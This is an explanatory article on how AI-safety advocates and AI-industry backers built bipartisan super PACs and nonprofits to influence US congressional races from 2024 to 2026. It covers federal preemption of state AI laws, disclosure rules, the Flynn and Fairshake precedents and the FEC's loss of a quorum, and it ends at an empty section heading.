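# Bipartisan political groups and election spending for AI regulation in the United States, 2024 to 2026

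## Why supporters of AI regulation entered elections

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to catastrophe. Its American advocates long worked through research, advice to officials and lobbying, and mostly stayed out of election campaigns apart from one expensive attempt in Oregon in 2022. Between 2024 and the November 2026 midterm elections, they built political groups with tens of millions of dollars to spend on races for Congress. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one led the largest of these, the Public First network. AI investors and executives launched an opposing network, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Both networks backed candidates of both parties, but they disagreed about how strict the rules for AI companies should be and whether states, as well as Congress, may write them.

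### What the advocates want, and what preemption would do to it

A 2026 Utah bill contained most of the advocates' requests. Sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, it would have covered developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a trade-press profile of Fiefia, the biggest of these companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. Advocates also want companies to test new models for dangerous abilities and outside auditors to check the work.

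Their other standing request concerns export controls on AI chips. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, and American companies design most of them, so the US government can slow a rival country's AI work by blocking their export. These controls have been loosening. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A year later, lawmakers of both parties were trying to write stricter limits into the annual defense bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

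Chip exports are a federal matter, but much of the rest had been moving through state legislatures. Preemption is a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Depending on its wording, a law passed by Congress can set a ceiling, which overrides state rules on the same subject even where they protect people better, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules.

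In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill.

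President Trump then pursued the same aim by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Secretary to withhold part of the federal broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national AI policy (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A president can threaten states with lawsuits and lost grants, but Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says a president cannot void state laws.

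That left the question with Congress. A House draft of June 2026 proposed to freeze state AI laws for three years, and Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote the draft, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting, which cover the core of the Utah bill. A separate clause keeps state rules that protect minors, so Fiefia's provisions on chatbots and children might have survived. After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan published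 an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The tech industry trade group CCIA wants one national rulebook for AI. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting requirements fall hardest on small companies, and that some may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. The group's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker, because it depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. At a debate with Schruers and Butler, Fiefia replied that states can try different approaches and that "three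 years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

None of the three opposed a federal law. The disagreement was over how strong it would have to be before states gave up any authority. This made every seat in Congress more important to safety advocates, because a single federal statute could undo years of work in the states.

### Effective altruism and a lost primary in Oregon

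A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. An independent expenditure is money spent urging voters to elect or defeat a candidate, without coordinating with a campaign. Hard money means donations directly to a candidate's campaign, which the law caps and the campaign must disclose. A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit that does not have to name its donors publicly and may not make election work its primary activity.

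People close to AI safety had tried this once before, in an effort that grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. EA became known for malaria nets and similar aid whose results donors could measure. A growing part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that people not yet born count morally, so preventing engineered pandemics or an AI catastrophe may matter more than anything else a donor can do. Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI since its founding, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds.

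The other big new donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to make money and give it away. His FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, including some for AI research. Some people in the field already disliked that so few donors controlled the money. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, complained that a small number of funders were selecting for ideas they already liked, knowingly or not.

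Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by Bankman-Fried, appeared in early 2022 with pandemic prevention as its stated focus. It spent by far the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th congressional district. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022) traced the connections between the two men. Flynn had studied the risks of AI at the Center for the Governance of AI in Britain. His former boss at Oxford, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, was awarding pandemic-preparedness grants at Open Philanthropy. Flynn's wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in the same months as Bankman-Fried. Flynn said that he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried, who told Puck that he had not met Flynn.

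The hard money came largely through this circle. In a post on an EA forum, Snyder-Beattie urged readers to give Flynn the legal maximum of $5,800 and estimated that a win could be worth more than $50 million in donations. The post contained little about Oregon. Flynn's campaign reported raising $830,000, most of it from outside the state.

Super PACs spent far more. Protect Our Future spent $11.4 million for Flynn, which Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) called a record for one committee backing a candidate in a House primary. Its ads presented him as a friend of seniors and a job creator. Justice Unites Us, a committee whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent another $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Voters learned only after the primary that Protect Our Future had supplied this money.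 House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, added roughly $1 million, which six of Flynn's rivals condemned in a joint statement.

Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative, and conceded before ten o'clock on election night. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported that she led him 41 percent to 19 in early returns. One constituent had called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" in a local paper, and another thought he was a Russian bot.

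Flynn had weaknesses as a candidate apart from his funding. He had voted in two of the previous 30 elections, and he annoyed environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the spotted owl. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) adds that he never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. A candidate with stronger local ties might have benefited more from the same millions, and one primary cannot establish that outside money backfires. Still, it is easy to see why people objected to the money. Most voters first learned of Flynn through advertising, and since nobody explained why a billionaire in the Bahamas wanted him in Congress, people came up with their own explanations. Bankman-Fried had recognized this risk but played it down, saying on a podcast that for someone who wants to do good, "there's a limit to how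 much it makes sense to worry about the PR."

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, six months after the primary. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised, so AI safety lost a major source of funding. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for taking customers' money, some of which prosecutors said had gone into political donations. The most famous member of the movement that provided much of AI safety's money was now a convicted fraudster. Any later political group with donors from the same circles could expect opponents to mention him.

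### Fairshake, the model that worked

The crypto industry itself recovered much faster in politics. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, and affiliated committees put $133 million into congressional races. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the method. Fairshake first raised a very large fund, then spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a progressive in California's Democratic Senate primary, and helped defeat her. It backed successful challengers to Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman, two Democratic House members whom an industry group rated among crypto's harshest critics. In Ohio it spent $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic who chaired the banking committee. It also supported friendly candidates in both parties. Its ads focused on local voters'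 concerns and seldom mentioned crypto.

Fairshake's side won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000, but a committee that picks likely winners will have a good record whether or not its ads work. Its effect on sitting members of Congress may have mattered more. Doug Calidas, of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that "Democrats and Republicans are scared they're going to replicate that model." Even without proof that $10 million ended Porter's campaign, the possibility of facing the same sum can make a legislator wary of a vote that a committee's donors oppose.

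The crypto super PAC's record looks worse after the 2026 midterms. Brown won a Senate seat again, and the PAC "spent big and lost even bigger," as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. But in the summer of 2025, before those results, people in the AI industry had seen a recent success, followed by the first federal crypto law.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced its launch less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The launch statement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto ran the group. Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a firm with many Republican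 clients. Vlasto once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and was also working for Fairshake at the time. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, were also among Fairshake's biggest donors.

The network's design closely followed Fairshake's. Federal and state super PACs would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose its critics. 501(c)(4) groups would handle policy work, scorecards of legislators' votes and rapid-response campaigns. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. It later set up one super PAC for Republican races, American Mission, and another for Democratic ones, Think Big. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that Meta was preparing its own California super PAC at the same time.

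The founders said they had more than $100 million "already committed." Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million and the Brockmans gave $25 million, according to federal records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Reuters also cited a *New York Times* report that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Leading the Future would not comment on that report. Early in 2026, the group still planned to spend up to $125 million on the midterms.

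The group's stated aim is a single national framework for AI in place of separate state rules. At the launch, Moffatt and Vlasto complained of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation." The launch statement promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and listed no safety rule that the group would accept. Its spokesmen have since insisted that they want national regulation, and some of its endorsements support that claim. All three Democrats in a batch of endorsements reported by Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had said that AI needs rules. Andy Barr, whom the group backed for the Senate in Kentucky, wants Congress to block state AI laws. A national framework could be strict or nearly empty. Safety advocates assumed it would be nearly empty, because the industry had just supported a moratorium with no federal rules attached.

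Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who helped start Public First, told Bloomberg that his side had to enter elections once Leading the Future set out to repeat the crypto campaign. "I'd say Leading the Future was the forcing function," he said. The dates fit, since Public First followed within months. But the account also suits a group that would rather be seen as defending than attacking. Some donors near AI safety had also been willing to spend on elections well before Leading the Future, as in the Oregon race.

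Carson also made the more hopeful argument that voters already agreed with him. He cited polling in which more than 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. In a Pew survey, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. But people can hold such views without voting on them, and Flynn had lost even though his pandemic plans did not sound unpopular.

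## Setting up the legal bodies

Carson launched Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They wanted to pay for campaign ads and to argue for AI rules between elections. A super PAC suits the first job and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit suits the second, so, as political groups often do, Public First set up one of each and had the nonprofit give money to the super PAC.

### One nonprofit and three super PACs

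The nonprofit Public First Action is the parent of the network and gives money to three super PACs. Public First PAC (C00930503) may support candidates of either party, Jobs and Democracy PAC (C00928374) supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC (C00928390) supports Republicans. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in an online tracker of political money, lists these numbers, under which the PACs are registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. Anyone can enter them on the FEC's website to read the PACs' filings.

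The three super PACs follow the same rules. They may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The FEC forbids contributions from federal contractors and foreign nationals, and nobody may give in another person's name. Super PACs cannot give money to candidates, so they have to buy their own ads, mail and phone calls. An individual, by contrast, may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025 and 2026, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*.

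Public First Action can raise money more freely. It can accept gifts of any size, including from companies with federal contracts, and does not have to disclose its donors. It can lobby, commission polls and advertise about policy without limit. But tax rules do not let campaign work become its "primary" activity, and Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take this to mean less than half of its spending. That threshold is only customary, so a cautious lawyer might advise staying well below it.

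On the usual reading, a nonprofit that spends $30 million in a year can put just under $15 million into campaigns, including what it gives to super PACs. Each extra dollar it spends on lobbying or public education therefore lets it spend nearly another dollar on campaigns, if donors will fund it. Outsiders can check this spending on the nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, which shows its total spending and its grants to other groups, but the public copy leaves out donors' names and usually appears long after the election.

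The law did not require separate Democratic and Republican committees, since Public First PAC may support anyone. The split mostly helps with appearances. Ads must name the group that paid for them, and a Republican in a contested primary would probably rather have help from Defending Our Values than from a committee that had spent $13.2 million on Alex Bores, a Democrat running in Manhattan. The split also lets partisan donors give to their own party's committee. In the rival network, the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to the Democratic committee, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 to the Republican one. Public First's two party committees paid for essentially all of the $23.3 million in independent expenditures that Citation Needed counted for the network. However, anyone can look up the committees and see that they have the same parent.

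### Following one dollar

If a donor has $1 million to spend on electing supporters of AI regulation, the public will learn different things about each dollar depending on where the donor sends it.

If a donor gives directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the committee has to list the donor's name and employer, and the date and amount of the donation, in Schedule A of its next regular report. When the committee spends the money on an ad, Schedule E shows the ad's cost and the candidate it supports or opposes. A voter can then connect the donor to the committee and the committee to the ad. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes these schedules, along with Schedule B, which covers other payments. The public learned from such disclosures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to Public First PAC, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI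 regulation super PAC* reported.

If a donor's money goes to Public First Action first, the donor's gift does not appear in public records. The nonprofit then passes the money to the super PAC, whose report lists Public First Action as the donor. The ad looks the same either way. Public First Action's $50,000 gift to Defending Our Values in December 2025 was reported this way. By the spring of 2026, the super PACs had received at least $5.5 million from donors nobody outside the network could identify, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Voters could see that an AI policy group had paid for the ads, but not who had funded the group.

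The nonprofit sometimes has to name its own donors. Federal law, 52 U.S.C. 30104(c), covers groups other than political committees that make independent expenditures themselves. Campaign Legal Center's *BigTent FEC complaint* (2021) relied on it to accuse another nonprofit, Big Tent Project, of hiding people who had given for political purposes and to fund its election ads. Even under that broad reading, the nonprofit does not have to name people who give toward its general work. When the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC buys the ad and files the report, so the duty to name donors who paid for the ad does not apply to the nonprofit in the same way.

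The ban on giving in another person's name is supposed to prevent abuse of this route. If the donor told Public First Action to pass the dollar to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the nonprofit would be a go-between and the gift could be illegal. But proving it would take evidence of the instruction, which might have been given by phone.

The same problem weakens the ban on federal contractors. A company with a federal contract may not give to candidates, parties or political committees, and FEC guidance applies the ban to super PACs and independent expenditures. The company's employees may still give their own money. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. After reports that Anthropic's executives might fund Carson's network, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* discussed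 whether the company could get around the ban through the nonprofit. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that lobbies for stricter campaign finance rules, told the paper that earmarking the money for a super PAC would break the law. He said none of his many complaints about contractors giving indirectly had led to enforcement. Anthropic later said it had barred Public First Action from using the company's $20 million gift to influence federal elections.

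Federal contractors that openly break the ban on political contributions have faced small fines. The FEC fined the Hamilton Company $56,000, less than a fifth of the $300,000 it gave to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle. Leading the Future took $100,000 from Perplex AI, which is legally separate from Perplexity, a federal contractor. Transformer raised the issue of contractor status but did not claim that the gift was illegal.

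### The Gottheimer ad

Public First Action can save its allowance for election work by running ads that do not count toward it. One such ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Gottheimer is a Democrat who has taken an interest in AI and elections. The ad praised him but did not mention voting.

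The wording matters because an independent expenditure has to expressly call for the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate. "Vote for Gottheimer" meets that test but "Call Gottheimer" does not, so a nonprofit can usually treat the ad as public education about AI policy. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies a less mechanical tax test that considers the circumstances, including whether an ad runs close to an election and whether it concerns a decision the official is about to make. Transformer concluded only that an ad like this does not necessarily count as political activity, which seems right. But the opening, "New Jersey needs leaders like" him, is odd for a message about policy and would fit unchanged in a campaign ad.

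A group generally has to report a broadcast ad to the FEC if the ad names a federal candidate, reaches that candidate's voters, and runs within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, even if it doesn't mention voting. The group can avoid this requirement by running the ad earlier.

The network divided its work along similar lines in February 2026, when it announced ads for two Republican senators on the same day. Public First Action paid for ads supporting Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Defending Our Values PAC ran the ads for Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was seeking re-election to the Senate, according to Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Federal rules on independent expenditures don't cover races for governor, so the nonprofit could support Blackburn without filing a federal report. The tax limit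 still applies to state races, so any ad that openly supported her for governor would count toward it.

### Coordination and filing dates

Under the ban on coordination, a super PAC may not arrange its ads with a candidate or party or make them at their request, as the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* explains. The ban concerns candidates and parties, so the bodies within a network may plan with one another. Carson could discuss strategy with all three super PACs but could not ask a candidate's campaign manager which ads to run. A vendor who works for both the campaign and the super PAC, or a former campaign employee, can also create a problem by passing the campaign's plans to the super PAC.

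It is hard to say where a group's independence from a campaign ends. A watchdog group warned that DREAM NYC, a super PAC outside the Public First network, had close enough ties to Bores's campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination. Campaign Legal Center sued the FEC (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026) over a 2024 opinion that, in the Center's view, lets candidates hand off campaign spending to others and conceal it.

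Super PACs report their income on a slower schedule than their spending on ads. In an election year, they choose between quarterly reports, due on the 15th of April, July and October, and monthly reports, due on the 20th. Both kinds of filer submit a year-end report by January 31. In a year without a federal election, quarterly filers report only twice. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic committee, on October 21, 2025, and the committee named him in its report of January 30, 2026, more than three months later.

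Ads have tighter reporting deadlines. Once a committee has spent $10,000 on independent expenditures in a race, it must report within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Voters can therefore learn of an ad campaign almost at once, but may not learn who paid for it until after they vote. Amodei gave his $1 million on May 4, 2026, but the filing that revealed the donation came after New York's primary, where the Public First network was spending millions on Bores.

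About a week before the November 2026 election, the FEC shut down its filing system for two days after an attempted cyberattack, according to *Compliance Notes* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Nossaman. Committees could not submit their 24- and 48-hour reports during the outage.

### How Leading the Future arranged the same parts

Leading the Future set up nearly the same bodies but started with the super PAC, which registered on August 15, 2025. Its Republican committee, American Mission, registered five days later, and Think Big followed in October. That month the network also announced Build American AI, a nonprofit that planned to spend at least $10 million on issue ads by spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

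| Purpose | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Public First Action | Build American AI |
| Super PAC for either party | Public First PAC | Leading the Future |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Think Big |
| Super PAC for Republicans | Defending Our Values PAC | American Mission |

The rival network later grew. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee. The Florida committee supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor. The two federal committees each received another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In mid-October, a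 new super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers.

The important difference is where donors put their election money. Leading the Future's biggest backers gave to the main super PAC, which had to name them and passed the money to the party committees. A reader can trace a Think Big ad to Leading the Future through Think Big's filings, and then to Marc Andreessen through Leading the Future's. A reader tracing an ad from Jobs and Democracy PAC may get no further than Public First Action. When Transformer compared AI groups in spring 2026, Public First Action was the only nonprofit among them funding super PACs.

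Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* objects that the industry network's layers also obscure where money comes from. This is true of Build American AI's ads, whose donors are private, but much less true of the election ads, because every layer that funds them files public reports. Even when donors are named, it can still not be fully clear whose interests their money serves. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave as private individuals, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms.

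Public First could have copied this arrangement and asked donors to give directly to its super PACs, as Amodei and several others did. It could also have published the nonprofit's donors. Either choice would probably have lost it some donations. But the law did not require it to keep its funders private, and doing so invites comparison with the openness it demands from AI companies.

### A complaint, and a commission that could not meet

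The only enforcement complaint known to target either network concerns Leading the Future. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on May 5, Campaign Legal Center accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding the firms they paid. Think Big had sent 96.8 percent of its spending, $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4 percent, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies had registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used mail centers in Nevada as addresses. The Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network, yet the super PACs reported buying polls, television ads, text messages, direct mail and consulting from them.

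A committee has to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion for Walter Mondale's campaign, it does not have to list the firms its vendor hires, as long as the vendor is a separate business that bargains at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test and exist to hide the real vendors. It cites the case of Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate in Louisiana, who paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins admitted he had wanted to keep the company's name off his reports.

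The evidence against the two AI committees is suggestive but indirect. The Center concedes in its complaint that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees. The law is also not fully settled. In a 2022 case, three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when its vendor was a mere conduit. Even a full commission might have split on this complaint.

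There was no full Federal Election Commission (FEC) to consult. The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a fine. One commissioner resigned in January 2025, and President Trump removed another, Ellen Weintraub, weeks later. Allen Dickerson's resignation on April 30 left three commissioners, so the agency had no quorum from May 1, as it told a federal court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). A fourth departure in October 2025 left two Democrats. Trump nominated two Republicans in February 2026, but by October 2026 the Senate had not held a hearing on either, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026). In December 2026 the period without a quorum reached 19 months, the agency's longest in half a century, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal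 Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

Leading the Future and Public First therefore did all their work for the 2026 midterms without a functioning regulator. Staff still published filings and accepted complaints, but the commission could not rule on the complaints or issue the formal opinions that groups use to find out whether a new arrangement is legal. In the 12 months before the quorum lapsed, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog then doubled in a year to 307 cases. Adav Noti, who runs the Campaign Legal Center, said the lapse had encouraged "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see." He has an interest in saying so, but a conservative group with its own stalled complaint expressed the same frustration to CBS News.

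The rules stayed in force throughout. Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases. People who file complaints can also sue the FEC for failing to act. When Senate Majority PAC did so in 2026, the agency could only tell the judge that it lacked the authority to defend itself.

No ruling on the complaint against Think Big and American Mission has appeared, and no complaint against the Public First network has become public. The lack of a public complaint is weak evidence that Public First followed the rules, since the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes them and people who file them do not always announce it. The government has five years to seek civil penalties in court, and UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reported that 95 of the waiting cases were nearing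 that limit. The AI committees' payments began in late 2025, so a restored commission would have until late 2030 to act on the earliest payments.

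## Choosing leaders from both parties

Brad Carson had been running Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group that lobbies Congress, for about two years when he and Chris Stewart launched Public First. Carson has led both ARI and the election network, and much of what the network later asked for came from the same concerns as ARI's work.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

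Carson and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023 and announced it on March 6, 2024. Carson became president and Gastfriend executive director. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), Carson realized while he was Under Secretary of the Army that AI would transform warfare. After ChatGPT appeared, he decided that Congress also needed advice on civilian uses, from a bipartisan team outside Silicon Valley.

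Brad Carson had a long career in government but had not worked in AI research. He represented eastern Oklahoma in the House from 2001 to 2005, where he belonged to the Blue Dogs, a group of conservative Democrats, and he lost a Senate race to the Republican Tom Coburn in 2004. He later ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses, served in Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer and held senior civilian posts in the Pentagon under President Obama. He became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021 and left in May 2025 to concentrate on Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

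*Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) divided the work of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) into current harms, national security and "emerging risks." Current harms included biased algorithms and election interference, national security included export controls, and emerging risks were threats that might develop unpredictably as AI improved. A legislator who thought talk of catastrophe was far-fetched could still work with ARI on chip exports or election interference.

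ARI modeled most of its first proposals on rules for older industries. It wanted an auditing board for AI like the one Congress set up to oversee the auditors of public companies. It also proposed a club of democracies to coordinate the AI supply chain, based on the group of countries that controls nuclear exports. Banks have to check who their customers are, and ARI wanted a similar rule to limit who could use American cloud computers to train AI models. It also asked for a database of AI incidents and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which it expected to become the main federal regulator. Carson told Axios that "the regulatory toolkit of government is adaptable," a sensible reply to people who say Washington cannot regulate something so new. Auditing would be harder to adapt, because financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules that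 took decades to settle, and an AI auditor in 2024 had no comparable rulebook.

The founders recruited people who knew Congress and the agencies. Doug Calidas, who had worked for the Democratic senators Joe Manchin and Amy Klobuchar, handled government relations. The advisory board included the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Diane Rinaldo, a former acting head of the federal telecommunications agency. Carson said that Republicans and libertarians on the board would help show support across the political spectrum. ARI reported $230,000 in lobbying expenses in a quarterly filing with the U.S. Senate (2024) that October, a small amount compared with the election budgets that came later.

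Carson and Gastfriend supplied the seed money for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) themselves. Axios identified Gastfriend as an effective altruist at the time, so his connection to the movement was public from the start. The founders promised to rely on individual donors and take no money from industry. Foundations and other organizations have since donated too. On its website, in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI thanks Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and several individuals, including the two founders. The list omits amounts and dates, so an outsider cannot tell how much ARI depends on any one donor, though Public First Action publishes even less about its own donors.

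ARI also refuses money from for-profit corporations, but Public First Action accepts it, and its largest known donor is Anthropic. ARI is not one of the network's four bodies, but Carson leads both ARI and the network, so people who hear him speak may not know which one he is representing. In March 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its gift, The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson* (2026) introduced him as the president of ARI.

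### Two former congressmen

Carson and Stewart announced Public First in late November 2025. They aimed to raise $50 million for the super PACs, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, which relayed a report in The Hill. By February 2026 they had reportedly increased the target to $75 million. Carson led one party's committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart led the other's, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed.

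Stewart is an Air Force veteran and bestselling author who ran an energy and environment consulting firm before he entered politics. He represented Utah in the House for more than a decade and sat on the Intelligence Committee. He was interested in regulating technology companies well before he was asked to lead a super PAC, and in early 2023 he proposed a law to keep children under 16 off social media. He resigned from the House later that year to spend more time with his wife, who was ill.

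Stewart also had a current position in Republican policy circles. In October 2025, about six weeks before the Public First launch, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made him chair of its new AI team. In the institute's announcement, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), Stewart said the team's approach took inspiration from the administration's AI Action Plan. He spoke of protecting American families and workers and of keeping the United States ahead in AI.

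In an interview with Deseret News (2026), Stewart said nobody understood better than he did how important it was to beat China in AI. But he said he had also seen the risks through the Intelligence Committee's role in approving Project Maven, a program to bring AI into military intelligence. He wanted AI policy to provide privacy, protection for children, and testing of new models before release to learn what threats they pose.

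At the launch, Carson gave a slightly different list of "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity," as quoted by Urwin in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. The risk to humanity, which first brought many AI safety donors and researchers to the subject, comes last. Most voters have probably thought more about their children and jobs, so the order makes sense for a campaign. A candidate can also agree with most of the platform without having any view on catastrophic risk.

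Public First Action makes the same main demands as other safety groups: more openness from the leading AI companies, export controls on chips and no preemption of state laws. Its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its issues. It has also avoided some popular arguments. For example, Defending Our Values takes no position on data centers, although they were a major issue in the Utah primaries where it spent money. Staying neutral lets the network support both candidates who welcome a data center and candidates who want to block one.

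Stewart, like Carson, relied on polling. He called AI regulation "an 80/20 issue" and not particularly partisan, because most voters wanted guardrails even if they slowed development. Such surveys are good evidence that a Republican can support AI rules without annoying most of his voters, but weaker evidence that they support any particular bill, since "guardrails" could mean an age limit for chatbots or a federal license for new models.

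The founders also differ in emphasis over who should write the rules. Stewart told Deseret News that the purpose was to argue for guidance "from the federal government." The White House had just stopped the Republican bill in Utah, his own state. He was "disappointed" by this but encouraged by Trump's recent orders requesting early federal access to new models. His criticism was mild, and a harsher response might have made him less useful to a network that needed Republican candidates to accept its help.

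### What former members bring, and what they cannot change

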